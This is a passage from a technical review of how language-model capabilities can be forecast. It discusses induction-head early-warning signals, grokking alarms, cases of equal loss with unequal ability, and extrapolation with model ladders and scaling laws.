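where $N$ is the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form, $B$ the number of sequences per update and $C$ the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and the size of the model made no significant difference. A developer could calculate this before training starts, without any loss curve or test.

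However, the formula gives the same answer for every random seed. Howe set out to predict the variation that remains among runs with identical settings, and counted the ability as present once a model predicted the second copy of a random sequence at least 2 nats better than the first in two consecutive tests. The 30 two-layer transformers met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The slowest needed 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest, barely above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance for the experiment to be worth scoring.

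Howe's alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the preceding token. Howe had registered rank correlation as the measure for comparing the head with the loss, and the head only tied with the best loss threshold in ranking the 30 runs (ρ = 0.977 for the head, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.995). The head's advantage was its median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the loss. Howe made lead time a required part of the score only after seeing the tie.

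Early behaviour was the worst predictor, since its gradual rise had almost no correlation with when the ability appeared (ρ = −0.03). All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this result, because behaviour was measured in nats, which give credit for partial progress. In these runs, the early warning came from measurements of the network's internals, and early behaviour alone was less predictive than the loss.

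How far behaviour lags behind the circuit also depends on the measure of behaviour. In a 125-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues trained on web text, the share of patterns continued correctly rose slightly later than the induction heads' scores. The average rank of the correct token among all possible tokens improved at about the same time as those scores. However, they compared behaviour with the induction heads, not with the previous-token head that precedes them.

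### Runs in which the ability cannot develop

Howe also needed runs in which the ability never appears, because a signal that always raises an alarm would never miss an ability. Ten models trained on the same artificial language with all repetition removed, so learning to copy would not have helped them. Five more had only one layer. None of the 15 runs set off the alarm. In the ten without repetition, the score for attending to the preceding token peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold. However, with no false alarms in only ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence.

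Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in these runs anyway, and worked out why it had not. In this language the next token depends only on the current one unless a pattern repeats, so without repetition, looking at the preceding token doesn't help predict the next one, and no head learns to do it. In real text, however, the preceding token nearly always helps.

Howe therefore built a second language, in which the next token also depends on the preceding token. In this language the head formed whether or not the model could go on to learn copying, so the signal gave false alarms in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The signal had looked flawless in the simpler language, so a developer who tested it only there would not have known that it detects a component with more than one use.

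To fix this, Howe required two conditions to hold at the same test: the previous-token head had formed, and the model's copying had started to improve. Howe chose this rule before the runs. It gave no false alarms in either language, and in the ten runs of the second language where copying developed, it ranked the arrival times perfectly (ρ = 1.000) with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Copying behaviour alone gave a brief early alarm in two of those ten runs. The early rise of the induction head's own score also gave no false alarms, with ρ = 0.988 and a lead of 550 steps.

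Over all of Howe's experiments, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the ability. If the combined alarm came 1,900 steps before the ability, that puts it at around step 10,000. In the failed runs, the previous-token head had crossed its threshold by step 4,400. If it forms that early in the successful runs too, the behavioural condition is usually the last to be met and so sets the time of the alarm. Early behaviour may then help predict when the ability will appear in the second language, although it did not in the first.

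### New settings and public models

A rule fitted to 30 similar runs may not work elsewhere. Before training new models, Howe posted the original rule in a public repository, with a forecast that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Copying appeared within that range in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in nine of ten runs with a newly generated language. The alarm did not go off in six more runs without repetition, three in each setting.

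Then Howe halved the learning rate, and the gap between alarm and arrival grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the batch size stretched it by 2.35. The fixed interval had survived only because the earlier changes had left the pace of learning roughly the same. Across 80 runs, a proportion worked better than a number of steps:

$$t_{\text{arrival}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. After an alarm at step 6,000, copying should appear around step 7,140, and between 6,660 and 8,160. Howe found this pattern after the fact, then tested it on five new runs at another learning rate, and all five fell inside the range.

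Nobody knows why the proportion is about the same across these settings. Howe suggests that the different things a model can learn compete for training updates, which delays the ability and widens the gap too. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* offers some independent support for the idea of competition. On a small artificial task, models first settled on predicting from the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and this simpler solution seemed to delay the induction heads.

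Howe also looked for the same order of events in five public Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. In all five, the previous-token head formed one to eight saved checkpoints before copying appeared. In four, the head also formed before training reached the best loss threshold. Loss gave one checkpoint of real warning, which was better than Howe had predicted. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the head's score was already 0.37, while the copying advantage was only 0.022 nats. The advantage rose to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint.

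All five Pythia models made the jump at about 2.1 billion tokens, as Aoyama and colleagues would expect, because the models share batch size and sequence length. They therefore cannot be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. The smallest model later lost much of the mechanism behind the ability, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so correctly detecting an ability early in training does not guarantee that the finished model will be as good at it.

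The evidence from the OLMo family is thinner. In the first OLMo model, Howe found a clear previous-token head and a copying advantage of 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens. The advantage had passed 2 nats by the 12-billion-token checkpoint. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens without any copying advantage, and copying had appeared by 21 billion. Because the checkpoints are so far apart, the head could have preceded copying by anything from very few tokens to nearly 20 billion. Aoyama's group had thought OLMo's public checkpoints, which start at 4 billion tokens, were probably too late to catch the change. The two studies may disagree partly because Aoyama's group measures when the heads begin to form, whereas Howe waits for strong copying.

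### Other warning signals from inside and outside the network

Internal signals do not always give useful forecasts. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) proposes a signal that can be used without knowing the mechanism behind grokking. Xu updates the network on two batches of training data in both orders and measures the difference between the resulting weights, which indicates how curved the loss is around the current weights. Xu raises an alarm when this difference exceeds both ten times its starting level and an absolute minimum. On SCAN, where the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and one run gave no alarm. Lead times ranged from 44% to 97% of the time to grokking. Adding noise that increased the curvature sped up grokking by about 32%, so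 the signal may be part of the mechanism.

However, Xu's alarm is a poor guide to when the ability will arrive. In three SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it went off at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and the networks grokked at steps 1,800, 16,000 and 4,000. Xu fits a power law between the lead time and the time of grokking ($R^2$ = 0.990). But lead time is the time of grokking minus the time of the alarm, so when the alarm comes very early, lead time almost equals the time of grokking. Much of the fit therefore follows from the definition. The alarm may also be prone to false positives. Xu reports that in arithmetic runs that never grokked, the curvature still grew 30 to 50 times, well past the tenfold threshold, so only the absolute minimum might have prevented a false alarm.

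Howe had similar trouble predicting grokking in 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but this fell to zero when Howe changed the training method so that the size of the weights no longer indicated progress. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, though it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. In one set of arithmetic runs, no signal could keep false alarms below 5%, because failed runs looked more promising than successful ones did before their jump. A follow-up test showed that another internal probe, which had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training.

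The loss curve may also contain useful information beyond its level. Howe cites Notsawo and colleagues (2023), who used oscillations early in the curve to predict whether a network would grok, though not when. Howe's comparison shows that a simple loss threshold gives little warning, but a better analysis of the same curve might give more.

Howe kept the advance registrations in a personal repository rather than with a third party, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. The study covers only one ability, and even its public models are small by current standards. The forecasts also depended on an explanation of induction heads that Olsson's group published four years earlier. For most abilities that worry developers, such as breaking into a computer network, nobody has identified a component that must form first. A developer also has only one large run, and can't count false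 alarms without comparable runs in which the ability never appears. Howe thinks developers could produce such runs at any scale by removing the training data an ability needs or by blocking the ability in the architecture, but it is much harder to know what to remove for a broad skill.

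## Comparisons of models matched in size or in loss

Developers can rarely repeat a large run thirty times, but they can compare models that differ in a few known ways. If two models have the same loss but one is more capable, loss alone doesn't fully predict capability. If models of very different sizes get the same test scores whenever their losses match, knowing their size adds nothing to the prediction. Researchers have found both patterns, depending on what they varied and whether they fine-tuned the models before testing them.

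### Equal loss, unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, produced models with almost identical losses and looked for differences between them. To find out how low the loss could go, they generated the training text themselves, for instance from a random grammar. The expected loss then splits into two parts,

$$L = H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

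where $H$ is the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the rules of the grammar, and the second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the grammar text, $H$ is 3.196. The models filled in a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, and training continued until the loss had almost reached this floor. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to recover facts about the grammatical structure of a sentence.

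| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose activations are the correct probabilities for the hidden tokens. It has a perfect loss but the worst results. Loss depends only on the output probabilities, which many different sets of activations can produce, whereas the classifier needs useful information in the activations.

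The adversarial model is contrived because Liu and colleagues added a training objective meant to worsen its later performance. But ordinary changes had a similar effect. At nearly equal loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text and by 2.0 points on more realistic text written by another language model. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss stopped falling, so a developer who watched only the loss curve might have stopped training too early.

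Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did distinguish the better models. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had 55.7% accuracy and a sharpness of 8.0 (the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), while the adversarial model had 50.2% accuracy and a sharpness of 19.3. The paper also proves, under some assumptions, that the randomness of training steps pushes a model towards flatter regions once its loss has reached its minimum. Flatness is calculated from the loss around the current weights, so at least in these experiments, the information missing from the loss itself was available without a behavioural test.

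Du and colleagues say the result from Liu's group may not apply to large language models, partly because these models are normally far from the lowest possible loss. Liu's group agree that training to that point on real text currently takes too much compute. Their experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but not that this often happens in practice.

### A higher loss and a better fine-tuned model

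Stronger evidence comes from Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, who changed one standard setting in otherwise ordinary training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma_t \lambda \theta_t$$

Here $\theta'_t$ stands for the weights after the usual update, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which many developers set to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, that setting shrinks the weights by about 0.01% per step.

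Han's group trained models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with up to 4 billion parameters and different values of $\lambda$. They trained some on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that Hoffmann's group recommended, and others on 140. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning. For each group of models, the table shows the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest validation loss and the value with the best average on the reasoning tasks.

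| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best $\lambda$ for loss | Best $\lambda$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, the models with $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. The two models with higher losses both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the first. The first and third differ by about 10% in perplexity, which is too much to attribute to chance differences between runs. All three models share their data, objective, architecture and size, so a developer would normally expect their losses to be comparable.

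The advantage of a higher $\lambda$ persisted when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining and several settings in fine-tuning. Lower loss still tended to go with better results within each group of models, but Han and colleagues call these correlations only suggestive because each group had at most ten models. The model with the lowest loss was usually good, but often not the best. They also think that for very large models with long training runs, a markedly lower loss may matter more than being easy to adapt.

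They looked for an explanation in the models' activations. A simple classifier could usually identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from these activations when the model had trained with more weight decay, and this accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. These models may therefore have needed less change during fine-tuning. As in the experiments with artificial grammars, an internal measurement revealed a difference that the loss did not. The study compared loss with results after fine-tuning but did not evaluate any test of the base model as an alternative predictor, so it is evidence against relying on loss but does not show that early tests are better.

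### Fifty variants of one model

Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal directly. To make the 50 variants mentioned earlier, they continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, varying the training objective, the learning rate, the length of the documents, whether documents were labeled by source, and the mixture of web pages, code, books and other sources. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense questions, questions to answer from retrieved documents, and questions to answer from memory.

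Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and the table gives each signal's decision accuracy over them.

| Signal before fine-tuning | Commonsense | Answers from documents | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot test, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot test, documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
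| Few-shot test, memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Average of all five | 62.2% | 59.8% | 56.4% |

Span-corruption perplexity also measures prediction error, but here the model has to restore short stretches of missing text, which make up 15% of the tokens. This measure slightly beat the best few-shot test on the commonsense tasks and trailed it by 9 to 14 points on the other two sets of tasks. One version of the loss was thus among the best signals in the study and another was the worst, while the behavioural tests ranged from 44% to 77%. These results don't support a general preference for tests over loss.

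Testing the ability in question did not help much either. Few-shot scores on the commonsense tasks correctly ranked only 57% of pairs by their fine-tuned results on the same tasks. One variant trained only on span corruption had a few-shot score of 56.5 on those tasks, among the lowest in the study, but its score of 75.3 after fine-tuning was among the highest. A model trained to fill gaps may be bad at continuing a prompt, which fine-tuning can correct.

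### Why perplexity did worse than guessing

Perplexity was wrong on two thirds of the pairs, so it must have been systematically worse in the models that did better. One reason is that many variants were trained on objectives other than next-token prediction. On average across the study, these variants had an advantage after fine-tuning that their perplexity could not reflect.

The choice of evaluation text mattered too. Zeng's group measured perplexity on the Pile, a public collection that includes code, scientific papers and books. Among the variants trained only on next-token prediction, the one trained solely on general web pages had the worst perplexity. After fine-tuning on the commonsense tasks, it scored 71.6, against 70.9 for a variant trained on the standard mixture with the same learning rate. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models from different corpora by their perplexity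 on a shared public dataset. This makes the numbers comparable, but it favours the model whose training text most resembles that dataset.

Neither explanation accounts for the effect of learning rate. Five variants were trained with next-token prediction on the standard data and differed only in learning rate. As the rate increased tenfold, perplexity worsened with each increase, yet the commonsense score after fine-tuning rose from 69.8 to about 70.9. In five variants that combined next-token prediction with span corruption, the score rose from 70.4 to 73.4, while perplexity again worsened with each increase. As in the runs with high weight decay, the models being compared had the same data and objective, and the better model had the higher loss.

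Much of the document test's accuracy may also come from separating high learning rates from low ones, which a developer can do by looking at the settings. For each of the six objectives, out of seven, that involved something other than plain next-token prediction, the variants with the two highest learning rates scored between 42.3 and 43.3 on the test, and the other three scored between 34.8 and 38.0. The high-rate variants were also mostly the best after commonsense fine-tuning. The data may also contain errors, since two pairs of variants have identical values on all five signals, and one variant has a few-shot memory score of 0.12 where similar variants score about 20.

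### Shortlists and close calls

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the five signals. In each of 20 trials, they trained it on pairs from 30 of the variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20. Its accuracy was 75% for commonsense, 73% for answers from documents and 75% for answers from memory. To train such a classifier, a developer must first have fine-tuned a few dozen similar models.

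Part of the classifier's success probably came from using perplexity in reverse, favoring the model with the higher perplexity. That rule alone is right on about 67% of the commonsense pairs, almost as many as the best few-shot test. It would be a very poor general rule, because it depends on how learning rates and objectives happened to vary in this set of models.

Most of the errors came from pairs with similar fine-tuned scores. Zeng's group divided the pairs into fifths by the difference in score. In the closest fifth, the classifier and the document test were right about half of the time, and in the widest fifth about 90% of the time. Perplexity became less accurate as the difference grew. Developers lose little by confusing two nearly equal models, so the classifier and the document test are more useful than their average accuracy suggests. Finding the best model was harder. To be sure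 of including it, a developer would have had to keep the top seven or eight candidates. If these came from groups of 20, as in the classifier's other trials, the shortlist would contain more than a third of the models.

All of these signals came from the end of pretraining, just before fine-tuning. Zeng's group leave intermediate checkpoints to future work, so the 77% is not the accuracy of an early test. An early test would also have to predict the effects of the remaining pretraining.

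### Different sizes on one curve

The best evidence for loss comes from Du and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens on twelve tasks. When they plotted test scores against training loss, the points from all three models fell on one curve. At a loss of around 2.0, for example, models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, although smaller models needed more text to reach that loss.

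Losses measured partway through a run can mislead, so Du's group trained another 28 models from scratch, each with a learning-rate schedule that finished with its run. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final checkpoints again fell largely on common curves. The group also read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, an open model family with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of those points also followed one trend, but during the first 10% of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing in the charts might explain this, but the group could not check without the checkpoints.

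Over the checkpoints of the three main models, loss had a rank correlation of −0.996 with scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag (the sign is negative because lower loss is better). Much of this correlation arises because loss falls and scores rise as each training run proceeds. A more informative result is that model size made no visible difference to scores at a given loss. But Du's group never compared loss with an early test, so their results can't establish which predicts better.

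### Loss thresholds

The correlation was weaker on MMLU, at −0.804, and on C-Eval, at −0.831. As described earlier, scores on these exams stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The same happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues use this to define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If 0 stands for the level of guessing, the score is

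$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on model size as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, with $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ constant. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives the size at which the ability appears:

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

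An ability that seems to require a large model may only require a low loss, which a smaller model can reach by training on more text.

When an ability appears only below a certain loss, loss tracks progress toward it better than early tests do. A model scores about 25% on MMLU at losses of both 2.6 and 2.3, although by 2.3 it has covered three quarters of the distance from 2.6 to the threshold of 2.2. But the developer must already know the threshold, and can find it only by watching comparable models cross it. For an ability that no earlier model has had, the loss curve does not show where the threshold lies. The 2.2 threshold would also change with a different corpus or tokenizer.

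Tests of easier abilities might help in that situation. Scores on HellaSwag and on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, improved from the beginning, long before MMLU scores did, so a developer could look for a threshold on one of these tests instead. Du's group did not try this, and it would have the same weakness of requiring earlier models that had crossed the threshold.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

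More recent work extends the one-curve result to models that reuse their training data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, study what developers can do when they run out of fresh text but still have computing power. They add a term to the loss formula fitted by Hoffmann's group:

$$L(N,D,D') = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

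$D$ is the number of fresh tokens, and $D'$ is the number of tokens made by repeating or paraphrasing them. In this formula, $\eta$ is the value of a reused token relative to a fresh one, not a threshold. If $\eta$ is 0.5, then 10 billion fresh tokens and 10 billion repeated ones are worth 15 billion fresh tokens.

The formula predicts only loss, so Qin's group checked whether lowering loss with reused text improved benchmark scores as much as lowering it by the same amount with fresh text. They plotted average accuracy on five tests against validation loss in bits per byte for models with 14 to 600 million parameters. The results lay on one curve, whether the models had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts downstream capability regardless of the training setting.

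That conclusion is too broad for the experiment. All the text came from one source corpus or was paraphrased from documents in it. The researchers also chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, so the experiment was unlikely to produce models like those of Han's group, which had a higher loss but better results after fine-tuning. They did not fine-tune their models. For harder tasks such as GSM8K and programming, accuracy was close to zero or to guessing, and the paper plots task loss instead. Agreement between task loss and general loss is weak evidence of whether a larger model will solve the problems.

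*Pre-training under infinite compute* supports the same conclusion. It also studies training on a limited supply of text, and the training recipes chosen on validation loss alone went on to do better on benchmarks. Han and colleagues cite this work in noting that larger weight decay lowers the loss when a model trains on the same text many times. In that setting, larger weight decay may also make the model easier to adapt.

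### What the researchers varied

A simple model reconciles most of these findings. Suppose that a model's final score is

$$S = c - bL + u$$

where $L$ is its loss, $b$ and $c$ are constants, and $u$ stands for everything that affects the score without affecting the loss, such as how well the model adapts to fine-tuning. Let $b$ be 40 points per nat. Two checkpoints with losses of 2.1 and 1.8 then differ by 12 points because of their losses, and a 2-point difference in $u$ doesn't change their order. Two rival models whose losses differ by only 0.01 get 0.4 points from that difference, and $u$ decides which of them wins. (These numbers are invented.)

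Du's group compared models with a wide range of losses, trained on the same data with similar methods, so $b$ times the difference in loss was large and $u$ hardly varied. Zeng's group compared models of one size and deliberately varied factors that affect $u$. If $u$ had been unrelated to loss, perplexity would still have been right at least half of the time. It did worse because certain objectives and higher learning rates raised both loss and $u$, making perplexity worse and the fine-tuned models better.

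Loss therefore ranks models more reliably when they share their data and objective, but the experiments with weight decay and learning rates show that this is not sufficient. Architecture also matters. Du and colleagues cite Tay and colleagues, who found that standard transformers and Switch Transformers (which send each token through only part of the network) can have the same pretraining loss but perform differently after fine-tuning. They also cite Shin and colleagues, who found that when the corpus changes, lower perplexity doesn't always bring better few-shot performance, so loss can mislead even without fine-tuning.

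Fine-tuning accounts for much of the disagreement. Du's and Qin's groups tested their models without it. An unmodified model answers a prompt with the same next-token probabilities that determine its loss, so its loss and its test score are closely related. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the score then also depends on how easily training can improve them. Since final capability normally includes post-training, the experiments with fine-tuning are more relevant to developers. However, they are smaller, with models of at most 4 billion parameters, and they adapt each model to individual tasks instead of putting it through the long post-training of a commercial system.

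For a developer, the type of decision matters more than the average accuracy of either signal. Loss is probably a good guide to whether training on another 500 billion tokens of the same text will help, but a poor one for choosing between two learning rates or weight decay values when the losses differ by a hundredth of a nat. For that choice, a brief fine-tuning run on each candidate is likely to be more informative because, unlike few-shot prompts, it directly tests how well the model adapts to further training.

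## Forecasts from small models to large ones

Developers make many decisions about a large training run before it starts, when they have no checkpoints from it to test. They can instead measure the losses and scores of much smaller models. They may use these measurements to predict a number, such as the large model's score on a mathematics exam, or only to make a choice, such as which of two datasets to train on.

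### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual way to get a number has two steps. The developer fits a curve to the losses of the small models and extends it to the size of the large one. Then, using the small models again, the developer works out which accuracy goes with which loss, and converts the forecast loss into a forecast score. In their simplest form the two curves are

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

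where $C$ is the training compute in FLOPs (arithmetic operations) and the other letters apart from $L$ are constants to fit. The loss can be the loss on general text or the task loss. The second curve is a sigmoid, which is S-shaped. A weak model has a high loss and guesses, so its accuracy is flat. Accuracy then rises as the loss falls, and levels off when nearly every answer is right.

Suppose that three small models have the results in the first three rows below, on a test with four options per question.

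| Training compute (FLOPs) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.30 | 26% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.06 | 33% |
| 10²¹ | 0.89 | 49% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.69 | 78% |

If the floor $E$ is 0.5, the part of the loss above the floor is 0.80, 0.56 and 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of it. Two more tenfold increases leave 0.19, for a loss of 0.69. A sigmoid with $a$ = 0.75, $b$ = 0.25, $k$ = −8 and $L_0$ = 0.8 matches the three accuracies and turns 0.69 into 78%. (The numbers are invented, and a real fit needs far more than three points.)

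The accuracy forecast is sensitive to errors in the loss forecast only on the steep part of the sigmoid. If the forecast loss were 5% too high, the forecast accuracy would drop from 78% to 73%. At a loss of 1.30, the same error would change the accuracy by about half a point. The upper half of the curve is also partly an assumption, since none of the small models reached those accuracies.

Two well-known model reports gave forecasts of this type credibility, though only one used both steps. For GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI forecast the average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). It fitted the pass rate directly to compute, without predicting loss first. Llama 3's developers (2024) used the two-step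 method, relating compute to the task loss on the correct answers and then using a sigmoid to convert task loss to accuracy. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the published Llama 3 result covers a single test, ARC Challenge, and earlier forecasts of this sort needed small models that used at least 5% of the target model's compute.

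### Model ladders

Bhagia's group wanted to forecast results on individual tests with less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. By the usual estimate of compute (six times parameters times tokens), the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much as the largest run in the ladder.

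Since the ladder varied model size and training length separately, the researchers first fitted the two-variable formula of Hoffmann's group to task loss instead of general loss. They then fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints from all the ladder runs. They averaged neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise, dropped the first 10% of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to help constrain the part of the curve that no small model reaches.

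The forecasts missed by 3.8 percentage points on average for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. They were within 2 points for both targets on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). They were worst on ARC Challenge, with errors of about 17% of the actual score.

Errors in the two steps can compound or cancel out, so an accurate final forecast doesn't prove that both curves were right. For ARC Challenge and the 7-billion-parameter target, the loss forecast was off by 7.0%, the sigmoid's prediction from the true loss was off by 7.6%, and the combined forecast was off by 16.9%. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that the group left out of its main results as too noisy, the first two errors were 11.4% and 4.3%, but the combined error was 1.8%.

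They also compared task loss with two alternatives for the middle of the chain. One was general loss on C4, a corpus of web pages. The other was a version of task loss that takes the wrong options into account. The table shows the errors for the 13-billion-parameter target, as a percentage of the actual score, on six of the eight tests and averaged over all eight.

| Test | Task loss | General loss (C4) | Task loss with wrong options |
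|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 5.0% | 20.2% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 5.7% | 10.5% |
| PIQA | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Social IQa | 2.7% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 7.8% | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| ARC Easy | 11.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| Average of eight | 6.1% | 5.4% | 7.9% |

General loss has a slightly lower average error, and its lead is clearer for the smaller target model, at 3.0% against 5.9%. Much of that lead comes from the two ARC tests, where the forecasts of task loss itself were poor. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss, because it predicts better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least noise. They also suspect that general loss did well because the C4 text used to measure it resembles some of the tests, and they expect it to do worse on tasks from other fields. Their recommendation is reasonable, but it depends on giving some tests more weight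 than others.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that wrong options make multiple-choice accuracy hard to predict. The last column shows results for one possible remedy, including those options in the loss. This made the forecast far worse on MMLU, although it helped on some of the smaller tests.

All of these results depend on the test format. Bhagia's group count the option with the lowest task loss as the model's answer, instead of showing all the options and asking for a letter. Models can't handle the letter format until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion has little to extrapolate from. The choice of format may help explain why MMLU is so easy to forecast here, when in other experiments accuracy stayed at chance until loss fell to a certain level. Predicting the large model's score in the usual letter format requires a different forecast.

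### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski's group, at Apple, drop the loss altogether. They fit accuracy $Q$ to compute with a law in two constants,

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The curve is S-shaped like the sigmoid, but it has no floor term because the researchers assume that unlimited compute would give perfect accuracy. (They offer a variant for tests with mislabelled questions.) The law applies when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, and in the main experiments it was 20.

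The researchers drop models within 5 points of guessing, which removes the smallest one in the earlier example. The other two have rescaled accuracies of 0.11 and 0.32, whose negative logarithms are 2.20 and 1.13. Each tenfold increase in compute thus multiplies the negative logarithm by about 0.51. At 10²³ FLOPs it would be 0.30, which corresponds to a rescaled accuracy of 0.74 and a score of 81%, compared with 78% from the two-step forecast.

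This is nearly the law that OpenAI used for GPT-4, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, while Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the log of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logs is −1.20. Averaging the logs gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always fails.

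The group tested the law by fitting it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then forecasting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. Over twelve benchmarks, the error was 4.7% of the actual score, or 2 percentage points. The relative error ranged from 0.6% on SciQ (science questions) to 9.7% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 13.4% on LBPP (programming).

In the comparison by Krajewski's group, the direct law had an average error of 2.0%, while the two-step method had 6.4% with a sigmoid and 6.7% with a straight line. The paper describes these as averages over all benchmarks, but the direct law's figure matches its average over just five multiple-choice tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so the comparison apparently leaves out mathematics and programming. The group blame the two-step method's errors on compounding, because a small error in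 the predicted loss grows when the sigmoid converts it. They may be right, but the two-step curves also fitted the training data less well on average than the direct law did, so a poor initial fit may explain part of the error.

Bhagia's group had also tried to predict accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, but missed by more than 30 points on average. Their fit may have done worse because they extrapolated 80 to 200 times in compute instead of 6.7, because their target models had many more tokens per parameter than anything in the ladder, or because the models they fitted scored much closer to chance. The direct law has not yet been shown to work over so large a jump in compute.

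It does not strictly need a fixed ratio. Krajewski's group also fit a version with separate terms,

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

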